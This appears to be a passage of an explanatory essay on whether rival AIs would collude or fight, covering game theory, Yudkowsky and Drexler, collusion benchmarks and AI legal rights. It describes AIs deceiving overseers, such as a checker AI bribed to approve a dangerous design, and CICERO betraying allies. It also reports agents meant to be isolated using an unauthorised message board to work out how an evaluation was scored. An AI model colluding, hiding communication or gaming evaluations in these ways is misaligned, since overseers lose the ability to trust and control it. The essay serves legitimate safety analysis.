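Repeating the game is a standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two AIs played it every year, and each would respond to a single betrayal by attacking every year from then on. A traitor would gain one point once and then lose 30 every year, so peace would hold even if each AI cared about next year only a thirtieth as much as about this one. But the threat of retaliation deters betrayal only if the victim would survive to carry it out.

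Patience doesn't help keep the peace if defeat is final. Suppose each agent controls half the world and gets one unit of value a year. A successful strike would give the attacker two units a year, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. An agent should attack if its chance of success is above 50%, however much it cares about the future, because the benefits of peace and of victory would last equally long. The agents would be safer if they could hide backups that survived an attack, or if a third agent would punish the attacker.

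The blogger doubts that a third agent would punish an attacker, because it would want to destroy both of the others. That assumes every AI wants everything. An agent content with a secure share would have good reason to punish an attacker that might target it next.

Peace between the AIs in this example is also bad for people, because the payoff of 50 is what each AI gets if they grow strong together, defeat humanity and then fight over the rest. The blogger thinks several AIs working together in secret would probably be the worst case for humanity, especially if they shared knowledge and destroyed any AI that refused to join. But he expects such alliances to be short-lived, because AIs that grew slowly would fear being left behind, and any of them could win human trust by informing on the others.

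### A coalition without humans

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent agents could solve these problems in a way that people cannot. Two agents that understood each other's code might be able to tell whether the other would keep a promise. In his 2022 list of arguments, he imagines people using one AI to check another's designs for microscopic machines. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the people who set them against each other.

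People couldn't join such an agreement, because they couldn't reliably understand the agents' code or prove that they would keep their own promises. Yudkowsky therefore expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

Including humans would take little from the agents. If twenty agents shared everything equally, each would get 5%, and adding humanity as an equal partner would reduce that to about 4.8%. But in a bargain among self-interested agents, each party's share depends on what it could gain by refusing the deal. If humans could neither threaten the agents nor offer them anything, they would get even a small share only through the agents' goodwill.

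Some readers of the discussion site LessWrong don't think the AIs would be natural allies. One argued that agents with very different long-term goals are in conflict over the whole universe, so an AI might just as easily ally with humans against another AI. Another replied that the AIs could still have a common interest. Suppose two AIs each value ruling the universe at 100, and value letting the other rule or being switched off by humans at zero. Defeating humanity together and then tossing a coin to decide which one rules is worth 50 to each.

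That reply shows that the AIs could gain by cooperating against humans, but not that this would be their best option. If one of them could get 60 by siding with humans, it should do that instead. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that developers can control AI goals precisely enough to build such a pair.

A historical analogy supports his view. One LessWrong reader pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. In the reader's example, a Native American who expected that his people could register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power would have been disastrously wrong.

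The colonial analogy is good evidence that rivals can make deals at the expense of a weaker group that has no part in them. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because most colonised peoples survived, and colonisers often wanted their labour. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France both found it useful as a buffer between their territories. Humans might likewise survive as a buffer between rival AIs, but only while the AIs found that useful.

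Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, offered a more hopeful comparison in a Twitter debate with Yudkowsky. He said that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, but the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers couldn't easily exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo answered that even if they could, they wouldn't want to. By then they were disagreeing about what AIs would want, which the comparison with lawyers can't settle.

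### How soon AIs could make such agreements

Another blogger expects an outcome between Yudkowsky's coalition and what the Foresight Institute hopes for. The institute, a technology think tank, wants diverse AIs to check each other as branches of government do. The blogger thinks AIs will eventually cooperate better with each other than with people, but probably not while they are about as intelligent as humans. Evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and developers may not select AIs for understanding other AIs. An AI's values may also be too messy to write down as a formula that another AI could inspect. Even if an AI showed its code to a partner, the partner might not be sure the AI was really running it.

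People would therefore have some time before a coalition formed, and might be strong enough to influence its terms. But the delay might not be useful, and the blogger says he isn't sure what people could do with it. Research that made AIs more capable might also make them better at verifying each other's promises, in which case the delay would end just as the AIs became most dangerous.

He compares humans to cats, which have trained people to feed and stroke them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to neuter cats, and cats can't take part in that decision. The comparison seems to fit a world where AIs treated humans well in most respects but decided the most important questions without them.

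### Preventing collusion by design

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could safely use several superintelligent systems without trusting any of them. He focuses on systems that answer questions and do limited tasks, and thinks developers can arrange them so that collusion is a losing strategy. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of Drexler's report, lists six conditions that matter.

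| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of one defector | The plot can continue | The plot fails |
| Similarity | They share a history and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes only through limited channels |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each happens once, and others see little of it |
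| Knowledge of the situation | They all share it | They do not |

Developers often have practical reasons to choose the arrangements in the last column, because several different systems give a wider range of answers and independent critics catch more mistakes. In Drexler's proposal, some systems would compete to suggest plans, others would look for problems in those plans, and people would choose among them. Specialised systems would then carry out each step while others monitored them.

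As with rivals defending against an attack, critics that are too alike might all miss the same plot, so adding more of them helps only if they differ.

Yudkowsky objects that if 20 entities much smarter than us could all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to think we could stop them. They might find a strategy the designers never considered. Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a proof than a general claim about smart entities. Neither has proved his case, but the burden of proof seems heavier for anyone who would trust the arrangement with human survival, because a single successful plot could be irreversible.

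Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems limited enough to be safe would be too weak to stop a more dangerous AI that someone else built a few months later. Drexler would instead use the limited systems to build strong physical defences before that AI existed, while the defenders could still gather far more resources than any later attacker. This might work if the careful developers had enough of a lead. It would do little if independent agents already ran their own factories, because no one could control what those agents knew or whom they talked to.

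Cost is another problem with Drexler's precautions. The blogger who compared us to cats thinks security-minded developers would pay for them, but typical ones wouldn't unless many people worried about collusion. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time for superintelligent advisers to help find a more stable solution.

### Tests and a real case of AIs working together

Researchers have started to test when AI agents collude. *Colosseum* (2026) gives groups of agents tasks that resemble work in hospitals, software development and logistics. Each agent makes some of the decisions, and all are meant to seek the best result for the group. One experiment gave two agents a secret communication channel without telling them to collude, and compared their behaviour with that of a control group that had no such channel.

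*Colosseum* measures collusion in two ways. One score tracks whether a pair of agents gained an advantage through its actions. For the other, an AI model rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, averaged over three versions of the model's instructions. Using both measures is sensible because agents could plot without acting on it or help each other without saying so. Adding the secret channel changed both scores, which supports Drexler's claim that communication matters.

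*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents that are supposed to be rivals will accept an unfair advantage. Each of 12 models is offered either a secret channel or a secret strategic hint. The models are told openly that the advantage is unfair to the other players, so an agent that accepts it can't have overlooked the unfairness. They play two games: Liar's Bar, a purely competitive game of deception, and Cleanup, in which players compete for resources but must also maintain a shared environment. The experiment uses six wordings of the offer to see whether they affect the agents' choices.

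These experiments are useful for finding which arrangements encourage collusion. But cheating in a game is much easier than keeping a bargain about who will control the world, because a superintelligent agent that trusted the wrong partner might be destroyed, while an agent that betrays its partner in Cleanup loses points.

AIs can also break alliances. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, a system from Meta that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human. It sometimes persuaded people to form alliances with it and then betrayed them. Human players do this too because the game rewards it, so CICERO's behaviour may reflect the game's incentives more than the nature of AI.

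The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-known case of AI agents working together in a real attack. METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. This is a warning for Drexler's plan, which depends partly on limiting communication. The incident is much weaker evidence that true rivals would unite, because the agents came from one developer, were taking part in the same evaluation, and seem mainly to have been trying to find out how it was scored. They were much more like copies of one system than competitors with conflicting goals, so they had little to negotiate over.

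### Peace through trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein think humans might share in the peace by giving AIs legal rights. Their model treats humanity and AIs as two players in another prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Under present law, an AI's owner can shut it down or change its goals at any time. The AI already expects the worst, so threatening to punish it adds little deterrence.

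A right not to be shut down might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. In one version of their game, humans respect that right but still make AIs work for them, which gives humans 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs prefer this to war, and humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone. But if an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which adds up to more than 3,999. AIs might also expect humans to take the right away later, because it burdens humans and doesn't directly benefit them.

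Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Courts couldn't enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because no victim would be left to sue, but they could enforce billions of small contracts. People might supply computing power, for example, in exchange for a new medicine. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and over many years peace could become worth far more than victory. AIs would then have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them too.

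With these payoffs, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to what each side gets from peace to remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner. Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better to fight, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade could therefore make an existing peace much more stable, but it might not bring peace to two sides that already distrusted each other.

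The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might, even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI could do some repairs in an hour, but would have to give up research worth $1,000 to do them. A person who took ten hours at $20 an hour would charge $200, saving the AI $800. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can make trade worthwhile between partners of very unequal ability.

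It doesn't guarantee a living wage, though. If a robot could do the same repairs for $5, the person could compete only by accepting less than 50 cents an hour. People might still earn something, but not enough to buy food if AIs wanted the farmland for solar panels. Income from property would last longer if AIs continued to respect human ownership.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which would face some risk in attacking humans. They accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people. They also treat all AIs as a single player, so they don't consider whether AIs would rather trade with each other. The proposal therefore seems more useful for the years before superintelligence, when it might help establish habits and institutions that later agents would have reasons to keep.

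One LessWrong reader suggested that an AI that helped exterminate humanity would then have to live with partners that had just shown how ruthless they were, so it might prefer an established system that already gave it a secure place. Another replied that legal checks and balances work for people because nobody can become very powerful alone. An AI could copy itself, so the other agents would have to notice and stop every secret attempt to expand.

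### War among AIs

If the agents failed to reach a bargain, humans could die even if no agent was trying to kill them. Power stations, chip factories and communication networks would be obvious targets in a war between AIs, and people rely on many of them for food and clean water. An agent might also destroy a city because its rival's data centres were there. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared humans facing a powerful AI to ants whose anthill will be flooded by a dam, even though the builder doesn't hate ants.

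A war between rival AIs could begin as quickly as a strike on humanity. Attacks on computers might last minutes, but many of the deaths would come over the following months, as fuel and food ran out. Isolated communities would be much more likely to survive than in a deliberate attempt at extinction, because no one would be hunting them. To kill everyone by accident, the war would probably have to make the whole planet uninhabitable or involve a weapon that kept spreading after the fighting stopped.

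People could also do more to protect themselves. The fighting would reveal the danger, and each side might want human help. Governments might be able to disconnect some systems or negotiate safe areas while the AIs were busy with each other. But even if humanity survived the war, the winning AI might have no rivals left, and the balance of power that had protected people would be gone.

War between AIs might also be much less destructive than war between people. The LessWrong reader who made the colonial comparison suggested it might consist mostly of hacking and propaganda. An agent that saw it was beaten could surrender and keep a smaller share. This fits the bargaining argument, since agents that could predict the result would gain by skipping the battle. They are less likely to skip it if they disagree about who would win.

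AIs that obeyed their owners could still make wars between countries more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI, or automate decisions about nuclear weapons because it feared having too little time to respond. But they add that leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to start a war over it, and that China and the United States would both risk nuclear retaliation.

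### Losing control without a war

Humans could also lose power even if the AIs kept the peace. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AIs that serve their own interests rather than humanity's. AIs that don't put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. Similarly, if a company run by AI makes better decisions than its human-run competitors, they have to copy it or lose business, even if all of them would rather keep people in charge.

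The table gives an invented example in which AIs control 1% of the economy at first. The part they control doubles in size every year, while the part humans control grows by 3%.

| Year | Human share of the economy | Size of the human part (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 78% | 116 |
| 7 | 49% | 123 |
| 10 | 11.5% | 134 |
| 15 | 0.5% | 156 |

After 15 years, humans would be more than 50% richer than at the start but would control almost nothing. Nobody would have attacked them, and they might not notice a particular year in which they lost control. How long they stayed alive would depend on whether the AIs wanted something people needed.

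Heat could be one source of conflict. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Six doublings would raise that to about 1,300 trillion watts, roughly 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and enough to warm the planet noticeably. A few more doublings would threaten human life in many places. If energy use doubled every year, this would take about a decade. The AIs could do this without breaking any agreement among themselves, and they might not regard it as an attack on anyone.

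The table compares these two dangers with a sudden strike.

| | Sudden strike on humanity | War among AIs | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time over which most harm occurs | Days to months | Months to years | Years to decades |
| Likely warning | Little or none | Rising tension, then open fighting | Many signs, most of which look like progress |
| What people could do | Very little once it began | Take shelter, choose sides or negotiate | Change laws, keep control of key systems or slow development |
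| Chance of survivors | Low if the attack works as planned | High unless the planet becomes uninhabitable | High at first, then dependent on the AIs |

Gradual loss gives people the most time to respond, but they would become less able to respond as it went on. In the example, humans still control almost four-fifths of the economy after five years and could probably enforce limits on AI ownership or energy use. Five years later, they would have to persuade the AIs to accept such limits. It would therefore be best to act early, but at that stage AIs would be making people richer and few voters would see any reason to stop them.
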